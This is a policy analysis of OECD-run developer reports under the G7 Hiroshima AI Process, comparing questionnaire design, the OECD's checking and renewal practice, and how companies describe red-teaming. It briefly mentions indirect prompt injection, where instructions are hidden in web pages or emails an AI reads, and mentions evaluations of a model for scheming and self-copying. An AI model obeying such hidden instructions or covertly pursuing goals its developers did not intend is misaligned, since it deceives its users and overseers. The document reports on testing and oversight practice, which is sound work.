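# What developer reports under the Hiroshima AI Process framework reveal about risk practices

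## The Hiroshima reporting framework and the organisations that have reported

The Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) is an initiative on advanced artificial intelligence that the Group of Seven (G7), made up of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, began in May 2023. The process produced a voluntary Code of Conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. It later produced a reporting framework, which consists of a questionnaire on how an organisation manages the risks of its AI and a public website that publishes the answers. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of 38 mostly wealthy countries, runs both. By 30 November 2026 the site listed 60 reports from 44 organisations, including the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and a preparatory school in Korea.

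### The Code of Conduct

The G7 leaders met in Hiroshima half a year after ChatGPT came out. Amid worries about lost jobs and fake news, they agreed to launch a working group on generative AI, which produces text or images on request (The Japan Times, 2023). They expected the OECD to take part. On 30 October 2023 they welcomed the two main results, a set of guiding principles and the Code of Conduct. The principles address everyone who builds or uses advanced AI, while the Code gives developers more detailed guidance.

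The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* consists of 11 actions. The first two concern finding and reducing risks before and after a system's release. They list particular dangers for testers to look at, including help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, models that copy themselves, harmful bias and disinformation. Under two more actions, developers should publish what each significant new system can and cannot do, and share information about incidents with other developers, governments and researchers. Another two cover an organisation's risk policies and its security, including protection of the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). The remaining five cover watermarks for AI-generated content, safety research, work on problems such as climate and health, technical standards,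 and the protection of personal data and copyright.

None of this is binding. The text repeatedly uses phrases like "as appropriate" and "where technically feasible", and it sets no numerical limits or pass-fail tests for developers. The G7 presented the Code as guidance to follow while governments developed more lasting rules, and promised to create monitoring tools to help organisations "stay accountable" for carrying it out. The reporting framework resulted from that promise.

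A few terms recur in the Code and the reports. Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a system fail or cause harm. An incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm, or someone misuses it or breaks into it. A system card, also called a model card, is a document that a developer issues with a model to describe its abilities, limits and test results. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as being able to give real help with making a biological weapon, that should trigger stated safeguards once a model reaches it. A safety framework is a developer's published policy that sets such thresholds and the safeguards tied to them.

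The Code mentions red-teaming and incidents but does not use the word "threshold". Developers introduced thresholds in their reports. According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary of the early reports, the organisations that use thresholds are those developing highly capable models.

### From a promise of monitoring to a questionnaire

In March 2024 Italy chaired a meeting of the G7's industry, technology and digital ministers in Verona and Trento. In the G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2024), the ministers resolved to develop mechanisms, with the OECD's support, for monitoring how organisations apply the Code after voluntarily committing to it. An annex listed two purposes, to foster accountability and to understand the "impact and effectiveness" of the Code. The second purpose is much more ambitious than collecting descriptions of company practice, and the OECD did not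 include it in the aims it later stated for the framework.

The OECD drafted the questions with input from a task force. The OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* lists 17 organisations on the task force, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, so the companies with the most to report helped decide what the questionnaire would cover. Other members included the French national metrology laboratory and SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management.

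From 19 July to 6 September 2024, the OECD tested the draft with 20 organisations in 10 countries, including large technology companies, start-ups, research institutes, universities and consultancies that audit AI systems. The G7 Italian Presidency's *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024) collects their feedback. They liked the draft's coverage but were more critical of its form. Fourteen of the 20 wanted the OECD to merge repetitive questions. Twelve asked for clearer instructions, with word limits and examples, so that answers would be consistent across organisations. Nine wanted explanations of terms they found ambiguous, including "advanced AI systems", "unreasonable risks" and "significant incidents". If two companies understand "significant incident" differently, their answers about incidents will differ even where their practice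 is the same. The feedback therefore suggested, months before any organisation published a report, that reports might be hard to compare.

The G7 members decided to keep the pilot answers secret so that participants would answer candidly, but answers to the final questionnaire would be public. Four participants raised concerns about having to disclose confidential or commercially sensitive information.

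The framework opened on 7 February 2025, according to *Reporting Framework* by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. At the launch, the OECD (2025) named 13 companies that had pledged to complete the questionnaire and asked for first reports by 15 April. All 13 eventually submitted reports, although Amazon's did not appear until the end of October.

### The declared aims

According to the OECD's *G7 reporting framework*, on the submission site, the results are meant to "facilitate transparency and comparability of risk mitigation measures" and to help identify and spread good practices. Transparency, comparability and the spread of good practices are different standards, and some are harder to meet than others.

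An organisation can achieve some transparency by publishing something true that outsiders did not know. Two answers are comparable only if they address the same thing on the same basis, so that a difference between them reflects a difference in what the organisations do. Good practice spreads only if somebody reads the reports, recognises a better method in them and adopts it. The OECD has been firm about comparability in particular. It promised "comparable information" at the launch in 2025, and the OECD (2026) used the same words for the revised questionnaire fifteen months later.

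That revision, version 2.0, came out in Paris on 28 May 2026, during France's G7 presidency. The OECD (2026) had tested it with organisations from seven countries. It adds tick-boxes to the questionnaire, which relied on open-ended questions in version 1. It also separates model developers, application developers and deployers (organisations that put an AI system to use but may not have built it), so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role, and it covers newer technology such as AI agents.

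The intended reporters also changed. The G7 wrote the Code for organisations developing "the most advanced AI systems", while Version 2.0 is for the whole chain of developers and deployers, particularly small and medium-sized enterprises. There is a sensible case for this, since a hospital or a bank can do harm with a model it did not build. But as the reporters become more varied, fewer of them have practices that can be usefully compared.

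### Who has reported

The OECD list gives each report a country and a date. On 30 November 2026, it held 25 reports from the first round, dated February to December 2025, and 35 from the second. Of the second-round reports, 31 are dated 2 October 2026 and four are from November. Sixteen organisations appear in both rounds.

| Country | First round | Second round | Different organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
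| Japan | 9 | 8 | 11 |
| France | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| United States | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Korea | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| India | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Romania | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Denmark | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Israel | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **25** | **35** | **44** |

Other publications give different totals for the first round, and the dates on the list explain nearly all of the differences. OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*, which announced the first publication in spring 2025, gives 19. TELUS Digital, a Canadian IT services company, reported in late May, bringing the total to the 20 covered by the OECD's September 2025 analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?* Four more reports in October and November brought it to 24, the number that Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) examined in *The HAIP Reporting Framework* for the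 Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The Indian IT company Infosys came last, on 29 December. The one real mistake is in the introduction on the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page, which says the September 2025 analysis covered all 25 reports, although five were published after it.

Large companies dominated the first round. Bogen and colleagues counted 18 reporters with 250 or more employees, three medium-sized ones and three with fewer than ten people, and Infosys adds another large one. The large reporters include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which are frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose models), as well as Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce. Many others are telecoms operators (NTT, KDDI, SoftBank, TELUS) or IT and electronics firms such as Fujitsu, NEC and Hitachi. The small reporters include Data Privacy and AI, a tiny German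 consultancy that used its report to describe how it advises clients, and Fayston Preparatory School, the Korean school, which has now reported twice.

The second round looks different, mostly because of France, which had no reporter in 2025 but supplied ten of the 19 newcomers in 2026. The French newcomers include RATP, which runs the Paris metro, the freelance marketplace Malt and the legal research company Jus Mundi. Among the others are the advertising company Criteo, listed under Luxembourg, and the Canadian software company OpenText. Cohere, also Canadian, is the only newcomer known mainly for training its own large language models. The number of reports rose by ten, but no other developer of the most powerful models joined Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which account for six of the 60 reports. Readers interested in the risks of those models therefore have much less evidence than the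 total suggests.

### Who is missing

Meta, which develops the Llama models, and xAI, which develops the Grok models, have not reported in either round, although Meta was on the task force. Mistral AI, the best-known French model developer, was also on the task force and pledged in May 2026 to report on version 2.0, but it had no report on the list by the end of November. Amazon and SoftBank reported in 2025 and pledged to report again, but have not yet done so. No organisation from Italy or the United Kingdom, both G7 members, has reported. The lack of an Italian report is a little odd, since the OECD built the framework during Italy's G7 presidency.

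Pledges were a weaker predictor of reporting in the second round. The OECD announced more than 50 pledges with version 2.0 and encouraged organisations to submit by 1 September to be included in its next analysis. Three months after that date, about 20 of the organisations that pledged had a report listed. Anthropic, NTT and Hitachi all reported, although they were not on the published list of pledges. Submissions remain open, so more of the organisations that pledged may still report.

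A missing report is weak evidence of how a company manages risk, because reporting is voluntary and a developer may publish the same information elsewhere. But missing reports do limit comparisons between developers, and readers cannot use the collection to compare Meta's testing with Google's.

Some organisations could not report even if they wished to. As the OECD rules stood in January 2026, a reporter's home country had to satisfy at least one of three conditions:

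- it is a member of the OECD
- it is a member of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), a group of governments that works jointly with the OECD
- it adheres to the OECD's Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, a set of principles from 2019.

China belongs to neither the OECD nor GPAI, so Chinese developers can qualify only under the third condition. None appears on the list.

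The rule also excludes organisations from some countries that support the initiative. Japan and its partners have gathered a Friends Group of governments that back the process, and Bogen and colleagues found 13 countries in it whose organisations could not take part, including Indonesia, Kenya, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. Three of the 13 (Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus) are uncertain because the European Union's own adherence to the Recommendation may cover them. The count of 13 may have changed since, as the group has grown from 57 countries when Bogen and colleagues wrote to 66 by mid-2026, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline kept by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP).

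## What the questionnaire asks and what the OECD checks

An organisation that wants to report first opens an account on the OECD's website. The OECD collects the name, job title and work email of the person registering so that it can authenticate the answers, and only OECD project staff can see these personal details. The organisation then fills in the questionnaire online, at any time of year, and can save a draft. After a few formal checks, the OECD publishes the answers in full.

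### The two questionnaires

The version 1 form, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections. Reporters answer 38 of them in open text boxes with no length limit. The other, question 1d, is a yes-or-no question about whether the organisation uses incident reports to help identify risks. Reporters decide whether to describe one model or the whole company.

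Many of the form's 39 questions have several parts. Question 1e covers how the organisation measures risk, whether a wide range of people can report vulnerabilities to it, and whether it rewards those who do. Question 2g has five parts on security. Organisations can easily answer only part of such a question. Salesforce's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) discusses only metrics under 1e and mentions the company's bug bounty (a programme that pays people who find flaws) under 1c. Someone comparing reward programmes by reading only 1e would wrongly conclude that Salesforce has none.

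The newer form, OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, keeps the seven sections and has fewer numbered questions.

| Section | Questions in version 1 | Questions in version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | 6 |
| Risk management and information security | 8 | 8 |
| Transparency reporting | 5 | 6 |
| Governance and incident management | 8 | 5 |
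| Content authentication and provenance | 2 | 2 |
| Safety research and investment | 4 | 2 |
| Human and global interests | 4 | 2 |
| **Total** | **39** | **31** |

The new version covers at least as much ground as the old one, with 31 questions and more than 40 lettered follow-ups. It probably takes less work to complete, since a reporter who answers "no" can skip many of the follow-ups, and ticking a box is quicker than writing a paragraph. The OECD's description of it as "streamlined" is therefore only partly true.

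Version 2.0 first asks reporters whether they are a model developer, an application developer (one that builds products on top of models) or a deployer. An organisation can tick more than one role and may also give its size. Each question carries symbols showing the roles for which the OECD recommends it. Twenty-one of the 31 questions are for all three roles, and another eight are for both kinds of developer. Question 18, on the sources of training data, is only for model developers, while question 26, on telling people that they are dealing with an AI, is for application developers and deployers. A hospital that only uses AI products would therefore still have 22 of the 31 questions to consider.

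Most questions pair a list of tick-boxes with a text field, and many have a space for naming the tools or metrics used. The boxes cover practices such as red-teaming, capability thresholds and incident reports. New questions cover AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with some independence, and whether the organisation publishes statistics on how people use its AI. Organisations can also report the staff time and annual expense of compliance work in an optional field. If enough do, the OECD will have some evidence of how much time and money reporting takes, which so far is known only from anecdotes.

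Tick-boxes make answers more uniform, but they also give whoever drafts the list considerable influence over what counts as a practice. This is a problem in the copyright question, where the listed safeguards include data cleaning as part of a "transformative" preparation process and training that makes "non-consumptive use" of data. "Transformative" is a term from American copyright law, where it helps a defendant argue that copying was fair use. A company that ticks these boxes takes a legal position but tells the reader little about how it protects anyone's work.

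### Privacy in version 1

Both questionnaires cover privacy, and the wording of the questions affects how much detail a company must give. In version 1, question 2f asks how the organisation protects privacy and guards against its systems divulging confidential or sensitive data. Question 3c asks whether it discloses privacy policies covering personal data, users' prompts and the output of its systems, which a company could truthfully answer with just "yes".

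Bogen and colleagues found that many version 1 questions asked some form of "Does your organization do X?" and drew little detail about what companies do. In their privacy example, companies tended to say in general terms that they had privacy policies and practices. They wrote little about specific measures, such as obscuring personal details in training data or stopping a system from disclosing personal information from prompts.

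The wording can explain only part of the difference, because 2f is a "how" question and companies still answered it very differently. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes several concrete measures. The company filters its training data to exclude websites that mainly collect personal information, and trains its models to refuse requests for private information even when that information is on the public web. ChatGPT users can opt out of having their content used to improve models, and can use temporary chats, which the company deletes after 30 days. OpenAI gives no figures for how well the filters or refusals work, but an outsider could test some of this, for example by asking ChatGPT for a private person's address.

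Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the same question in one sentence, directing readers to the company's Transparency Hub and Privacy Center. Those pages may well contain as much as OpenAI's answer, but the report itself describes no privacy measures. Salesforce lists five safeguards. One of them, "zero retention", directly concerns privacy: the language model never stores customers' prompts or its own output. Two others have little to do with privacy, since toxicity detection flags hate speech and dynamic grounding is meant to reduce made-up answers.

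Microsoft, whose report is also on the OECD site, answered the weaker question, 3c, with several paragraphs about its Copilot assistant, although 3c only asks for a yes or no. The answer mentions a dashboard where account holders can view and delete their personal data and stored conversations. Another company gave no detail even when asked a "how" question. Better wording helps, but a company that would rather not write much can still leave out the detail.

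### Privacy in version 2.0

Version 2.0 of the questionnaire keeps the phrasing that Bogen and colleagues criticised. In version 1, 14 of the 39 questions open with "Does your organization", and seven of those ask for no further detail. Version 2.0 also has 14 such questions, out of only 31, but each now has a follow-up that asks for details, examples or links. For instance, question 17 asks whether the organisation publishes privacy policies, and 17A asks for the links.

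The main privacy question is now number 10. It again asks how the organisation protects privacy and prevents disclosure of sensitive data, but offers these boxes:

- making information about privacy practices accessible to a range of people
- security controls such as encryption
- settings that let organisational customers make their own privacy choices
- privacy-enhancing technologies, such as differential privacy (adding statistical noise so that results reveal little about any one person) or synthetic data
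- other measures, which the reporter specifies.

Question 10A then asks the reporter to describe its key privacy measures and the data-protection standards it applies. Both parts are mandatory. This improves on version 1 because a company must tick at least one box, so it can no longer reply with only a link, and readers can count how many reporters claim to use each kind of measure.

The ticks are hard to interpret, however. Reporters tick whatever applies to "any AI technology" they develop or deploy, so a company that uses differential privacy in one minor product ticks the same box as one that uses it in every product. The box for privacy-enhancing technologies also covers methods that differ greatly in strength and cost. An empty box could mean that the organisation does not take the measure, that the measure does not apply to its products, or that the person filling in the form rushed.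 Almost any sizeable software company can tick the box for encryption, so that box does little to distinguish reporters.

OpenAI's 2025 answer would fit the new boxes rather badly. Its most informative parts, the filtering of training data and the refusals, have no box in question 10, although 7B gives the removal of personal information as an example of data-quality work. The opt-out for ChatGPT users does not quite fit the box on customer settings, which covers only organisational customers. All of this would have to go under "other" or into 10A, an open question much like 2f that a reporter could answer with a link. Questions about which products each measure covers and how the organisation knows it works would have improved the answers more than the boxes do.

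### What the OECD checks before publication

The OECD's page *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* sets out the rules for reporters. Under these rules, the Secretariat, the OECD's permanent staff, verifies that the organisation comes from an eligible country, that it has answered all the questions, and that links and other supporting materials are accessible. It does not assess or verify the substance of the answers.

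A report can easily pass the test of completeness. The OECD accepted Anthropic's pointers to its own website, as well as OpenAI's answer to question 1f, on outside expertise, which consists of "Yes" and a reference back to 1c. Bogen and colleagues note that TELUS Digital marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. That seems reasonable, but it shows how little the OECD can require of an answer. Version 2.0 recommends some questions only for certain roles, yet the general rules still require an answer to every question.

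The link check is also limited. The Secretariat can confirm that a linked page opens, but a company can rewrite that page the next day and so change its report without resubmitting it.

In an earlier disclaimer on its site, the OECD made organisations responsible for the accuracy of their information and told them to leave out confidential data. In the current one, it adds that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" submissions before publication. Reporters are now "solely" responsible for the content, and by submitting they confirm that they have obtained all the internal approvals they need.

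The OECD may also ask a reporting organization for supporting information that it will not publish, and may request extra submissions between annual reports. The unpublished information could help it check an answer without making a company reveal secrets to its competitors.

### The reporter's promise and the HAIP Brand

The OECD does not check the substance of the reports, so readers have to rely on the organisations that submit them. Every organisation must attest that its information is accurate and true to the best of its knowledge at the time of submission. In version 1, this attestation was a box at the end of the questionnaire.

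The promise covers only what the organisation knew on a particular day, and a report can be accurate in every sentence but leave out the most important facts. A report may also be some months old when it is published. Of the 31 reports that the OECD published on 2 October 2026, 16 give the second quarter of 2026 as their reporting period, which had ended three months earlier. Outsiders also cannot see who at the organisation made the promise, because the OECD keeps the registration details private.

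Reporters that commit to the Code and complete the questionnaire get a listing under the HAIP Brand, with their names, logos and reports on the OECD's website. The OECD states that by listing an organisation it does not endorse its practices or AI systems, or certify that it complies with the Code. A listing is still valuable to a company, mainly because people associate the company with a respected international body. The disclaimers are clear, but many people who see the logo will never read them.

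The OECD may remove an organisation from the Brand page on any of four grounds:

- it turns out not to come from an eligible country
- it has not completed the questionnaire in over a year
- it does not respond in time to a request for an extra submission
- its conduct is out of line with its report, or it provided information that was not accurate and true to the best of its knowledge.

The last ground is potentially the strongest part of the arrangement. It still applies after submission, so a company that reports a practice and later abandons it could lose its listing even if the report was true when written. But the OECD may act if "it is found" that an organisation has behaved this way, and the rules do not specify who would make that finding. The Secretariat has ruled out verifying the substance of reports. The page sets out no procedure for complaints, no standard of proof and no right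 of reply for the company. An outsider would probably have to report a contradiction to the OECD, with no guarantee that it would act.

### How many reporters have renewed

The 12-month rule is much easier to test, because the OECD list shows when each report came out. Of the 25 organisations in the first round, 16 had a second report on the list by 30 November 2026. The other nine were more than 12 months past their first publication date. The OECD says five of those nine pledged in May to complete the new questionnaire.

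| Organisation | First report | Overdue on 30 November 2026 | Pledged to use version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Lake Research & Education Service | 17 March 2025 | 8 months | No |
| AI21 | 20 March 2025 | 8 months | No |
| Preferred Networks | 11 April 2025 | 7 months | Yes |
| KYP.ai | 14 April 2025 | 7 months | Yes |
| SoftBank | 16 April 2025 | 7 months | Yes |
| TELUS Digital | 28 May 2025 | 6 months | No |
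| Milestone | 15 October 2025 | 6 weeks | No |
| Amazon | 31 October 2025 | 4 weeks | Yes |
| ABEJA | 18 November 2025 | 12 days | Yes |

The last three were only slightly late and may have reports on the way. The other six were at least half a year late.

Most of the 16 that did renew were also late. Judging by publication dates, only Hitachi and Infosys renewed within 12 months, and the other 14 took between 17 and 20 months. Publication dates make renewals look somewhat later than they were, because the OECD held reports back and released 31 of them on one day. But nine of the 16 still missed the deadline if we treat the reporting period on the list as the quarter of submission and assume that everyone filed at the start of it.

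Reporters had a decent excuse, because most first-round reports came due in March or April 2026 and the OECD launched version 2.0 at the end of May. Completing the old form a few weeks before a new one replaced it would have made little sense. The 1 September target for version 2.0 in effect gave them an extension, but this does not explain why six of the nine were still missing three months later.

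The OECD has also been inconsistent about whether annual updates are mandatory. Under its rules for reporters, organisations "must" complete the questionnaire at least every 12 months. When it published the first reports in 2025, it "encouraged" annual updates, and in May 2026 it "invited" them.

There is no sign that the OECD has removed any organisation from its list. On 4 May 2026, CAIDP counted 25 organisations with published reports, and all 25 first-round reports were still on the list at the end of November. The list gives each report's date but does not mark any as out of date.

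### Should the OECD check more?

The best argument for light checking is that reporting is voluntary. A company that dislikes the scrutiny can stay away, as Meta and xAI have done so far without penalty from the OECD. Bogen and colleagues want more informative answers, but they warn that asking for too much detail may put off smaller organisations, which have less staff time to spare. They also mention interviews by University of Tokyo researchers that recorded objections to a proposal to rank or score the reports.

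Proper verification would also be expensive. To confirm a company's account of its red-teaming, someone would have to read and understand its internal test records, and the OECD would need to repeat this for dozens of organisations as different as a metro operator and a frontier developer. The OECD has no legal power to demand such records and no clear instruction to try. It describes its task as finding ways to monitor voluntary adoption, which is much less than inspection. A superficial check might even do harm if readers took it as a guarantee of safety.

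Because the reports are published, customers, journalists and former employees can do some of the checking instead, by contradicting what a company has said under its own name. But this only works when the company's statements are specific, and Bogen and colleagues found that most responses were too high-level to verify easily. They also found that most organisations did not clearly separate measures already in place from those they were planning or trying out.

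Light checking may also weaken the incentive to take part, which it is meant to protect. A company with strong practices reports partly to improve its reputation, and Bogen and colleagues point out that it gains less if outsiders cannot tell its practices from weaker ones. Extra care in reporting brings little benefit if careless reports earn the same listing. This seems a more serious problem for the OECD than the cost of checking, since it wants the Brand to keep attracting participants for years.

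There are options between the present system and full inspection. Bogen and colleagues recommend that reporters disclose whether an independent auditor has examined any part of their submission and, if so, who the auditor was, when the audit took place, and what the auditor found. The OECD would not have to verify anything itself, and companies without an audit could say so. Version 2.0, released four months after this recommendation, contains no such question. Each year, the OECD could also use its existing power to request unpublished evidence for a few randomly chosen answers, which would give every reporter some reason to be careful.

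Enforcing the renewal rule would take even less work, because the OECD could check the dates on its own list without technical expertise or access to company records. Cost and mandate are good reasons not to audit a frontier developer's safety tests, but they do not explain why reports from March 2025 are still on the site without a note that they have lapsed.

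## What the reports say about red-teaming and other testing

Almost any AI developer can truthfully report that it tests its systems, so the more useful details are who does the testing, how thorough it is and whether a bad result can stop a release. In their 2025 reports, large American companies described their testers and methods at some length but wrote very little about what the tests found. In their answers on testing, none gave an example of a launch it had delayed or cancelled because of a bad result.

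The comparison below uses the 2025 answers of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Salesforce. The OECD list shows that all five reported again on 2 October 2026, so some of their practices may have changed. Japanese companies submitted more first-round reports than companies from any other country, and they may test quite differently from these five.

### What the OECD asks about testing

In version 1, the OECD asked organisations three main questions about testing: how they test a model or system, for example by red-teaming, to judge its "fitness for moving beyond the development stage" (1c); whether and how they use independent outside experts (1f); and how testing informs what they do about risks (2b). Two more questions covered secure test environments (2c) and the publication of test results (3a).

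Question 1c implies that someone reviews the test results and decides whether a model may leave development. But a company can answer it in full without naming that person or describing a result that would change the decision. Companies can also answer all of these questions without giving any numbers.

Question 2 in version 2.0 of the OECD's questionnaire has boxes for 17 practices, plus one for "other". Internal red-teaming and independent third-party red-teaming now have separate boxes. Organisations that tick the box for independent red-teaming then answer yes or no on whether a national AI safety or security institute took part. These institutes are government bodies that test advanced models, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Other boxes cover public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), expert judgement, tests in several languages, and risks from AI agents interacting.

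Question 2 covers practices "both before and after deployment" in a single list, so a tick for red-teaming does not show whether the red team tested the model before release. Testers who start after release can still find flaws, but by then it is too late to keep a dangerous model from the public.

Question 2.A is the biggest improvement over version 1, which has no real equivalent. The OECD asks organizations to describe how they decide to deploy a model or system, including who has the authority, what evidence and criteria they need, who must sign off and which safeguards must be in place. The answer is mandatory, but it is open text and the OECD wants it brief, so a company could simply list its committees. To answer properly, it would have to explain what happens when a model fails a test.

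### Different activities with the same name

A footnote in Version 2.0 defines internal red-teaming as imitating an adversary's attack "against an enterprise's security posture". The OECD took this definition from the Trade and Technology Council, a forum of the European Union and the United States. It fits the traditional use of the term in computer security but leaves out much of what AI companies call red-teaming.

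Many AI red-teamers write prompts designed to make a model produce harmful content, such as answers that are biased or false or that it should have refused to give. Google (2025) reports that its Content Adversarial Red Team looks for such weaknesses before a product launch. At Salesforce, employees from around the world invented detailed personas and used them to check whether the AI treated some kinds of people worse than others.

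Other red teams attack the company itself. OpenAI works with the security firm SpecterOps, which simulates realistic attacks on its corporate, cloud and production systems. These tests can reveal how a thief might steal a model, but not whether ChatGPT would help someone make a weapon. The work of Google's AI Red Team falls in between. It imitates real attackers but concentrates on those who might target AI systems, for example through indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or email that the AI will later read.

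Tests for dangerous capabilities check whether a model can do something like carry out a cyberattack or copy itself to other computers, so testers try to bring out its full ability. Google gives its models extra tools during these tests to avoid underestimating them. A high score means the model could be more dangerous, whereas a high score on a test of harmful content usually means it is safer. OpenAI tests for chemical, biological and cyber capabilities, and for the ability to act autonomously.

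Companies disagree about whether this last kind of work is red-teaming. Google distinguishes evaluations, which mostly cover known risks, from red-teaming, which also looks for unknown ones. Microsoft similarly uses red-teaming to find risks and automated measurement to gauge them. OpenAI lists red-teaming as one of its evaluation methods.

Outside reviewers may do any of these activities. They may be specialists who spend months with an unreleased model, but Google also counts hackers at the DEF CON conference and people who report flaws for a reward as external red-teamers.

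Developers also order their tests differently. Salesforce first scores a model on measures such as bias and privacy, then uses red-teaming to investigate any low scores. Microsoft starts with red-teaming and uses the risks it finds to decide what to measure. A small number of red-teaming exercises at Salesforce could therefore mean that its models scored well or that its benchmarks missed something, while at Microsoft it would more likely mean that the company had not searched thoroughly for risks.

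The OECD's footnote adds slightly to this confusion. Read literally, it lets a company tick "internal red teaming" for testing its office network, even if it tested no AI. A company that pays people to try to make a chatbot produce hateful text should arguably leave the box empty. Most reporting companies will probably ignore the footnote and tick the box anyway, in which case the tick could refer to almost any of these activities.

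### Who does the testing, and when

Microsoft gives the clearest account of how it divides red-teaming work. Its AI Red Team, set up in 2018 and independent of the product teams, tests the models and products that the company considers high-risk. Product teams generally red-team everything else themselves, and Microsoft reviews that work when it assesses whether a product is ready to launch.

The independence matters because a product team may not want to find a serious problem just before a deadline. Much then depends on which products Microsoft classes as high-risk, but its answers on testing don't give the criteria or the share of products that qualify.

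Microsoft, Google and Salesforce also automate some of the work. In Microsoft's system, one AI model plays a hostile user and another judges the responses, following instructions written by human experts. The company compares the AI judge's labels with human ones and adjusts the instructions where the labels differ. Google trains AI agents to look for weaknesses in other AI systems. Salesforce uses "fuzzing", which generates random variations on attacks that have already worked and records whether the model passes or fails each one. Fuzzing should be good at finding attacks similar to known ones, but it is less likely to find a completely new one. Salesforce says automated testing adds to human testing rather than replacing it.

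OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all describe testing at several stages. OpenAI runs evaluations from early development until after release. Google releases products first to its own staff, then to trusted outside testers and then to a small share of users. It repeats some tests after launch to check that products still follow its policies. Microsoft's AI Red Team also tests products again after launch, for instance around elections.

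Salesforce's answers are harder to reconcile. Under question 2c, the company wrote that it does all its testing internally and before launch. But under 1c it recommended bug bounties for catching new harms after launch, and under 1f it reported outsourcing the testing of a research model and two products for software developers. Its answer to 2c may cover only some kinds of testing.

Developers' answers to the same question varied on security during tests. OpenAI uses restricted environments for some testing, such as work on unreleased models or with sensitive data. Microsoft's AI Red Team sets up a secure virtual machine "whenever possible" and requires special permission to access stored results. Google says it tests in "appropriately secured environments", a phrase that could cover any environment it considered secure enough. Version 2.0 replaces this open question with a list of 15 measures,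 including limits on a test system's access to the internet. A list is better here because a company can give a fairly definite answer about whether it isolates test systems from the internet.

### The outside testers

The best-known figures from the first round came from OpenAI, which worked with more than 100 outside red-teamers before it launched GPT-4o. Together they spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries. For several months before release, they had access to versions of the model from different stages of training and safety work, so they could test it while OpenAI still had time to change it.

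OpenAI's figures on testers are for GPT-4o, which was almost a year old when the OECD published the report in April 2025. OpenAI gave no such figures for any later model. The number of testers is a poor measure of how much testing they did, because each could have spent an afternoon or a month on the model. With 45 languages among little more than 100 people, some languages may have had only one tester.

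For its o1 model, OpenAI named two outside evaluators of advanced AI, METR and Apollo. Apollo tested the model for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. METR tested how well the model could work autonomously and do AI research. OpenAI had also worked with the American and British government institutes, and signed voluntary agreements with both in August 2024. The HAIP report omits the outside evaluators' results but links to the o1 system card, where OpenAI reported on Apollo's and METR's tests.

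Google described outside testing of Gemini 1.5, again an old model, since it had already released Gemini 2.0 and 2.5. The testers included subject experts and an unnamed government body, and they designed their own methods. Some groups worked on the tests full-time, and others worked one or two days a week. The other four companies gave no information about testers' working time in their answers on testing. Google did not say how many groups took part or for how many weeks, so readers cannot work out the total time.

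Google called these groups independent, and choosing their own methods is an important part of independence. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) adds details that the HAIP report leaves out. The institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced technology, drew on a Google technical report and a survey of companies. It found that Google DeepMind pays its external evaluators for their time. Google's own experts then review the outputs, rate the severity of any harm and write the reports.

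Paying testers is normal and probably necessary, since few organisations could afford to do weeks of skilled work for nothing. Company control over the write-up is more concerning, because a company could rate a serious problem found by an outside group as minor, and the public would have no way of knowing. OpenAI also keeps some control, as it reports outside evaluators' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant".

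Microsoft named no outside evaluator in its answers on testing. It wrote that qualified external experts take part "as appropriate" in evaluating its most capable models. Outside experts also help write test prompts, refine definitions of harm and translate material for tests in other languages. This help is useful, but it is not an independent check on the company.

Microsoft had more testing work to report by 2026. According to IT Brief UK, a technology news site, the company had worked on evaluation over the previous year with government institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Singapore. It had also started an External Red Team Alliance with 18 universities on six continents.

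Salesforce counted two external red-teaming exercises up to September 2024. On version 2.0, it could tick the box for independent red-teaming because of these, just as OpenAI could for its 100 testers and several specialist organisations. The question about government institutes would distinguish the two companies somewhat better, but a company can answer "yes" if an institute has tested any of its models, even if not the newest.

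### What happens after a bad result

Question 2b produced some of the weakest answers in the reports. Salesforce wrote only one sentence, saying that it passes the results to the relevant teams, which improve the model or create new guardrails. Google described in general terms how rigorously it tests, repeated two sentences from its answer to 1c and referred readers back to that answer. Microsoft described improvements to its measurement tools, such as support for audio, and said that measurement helps it decide which fixes to prioritise.

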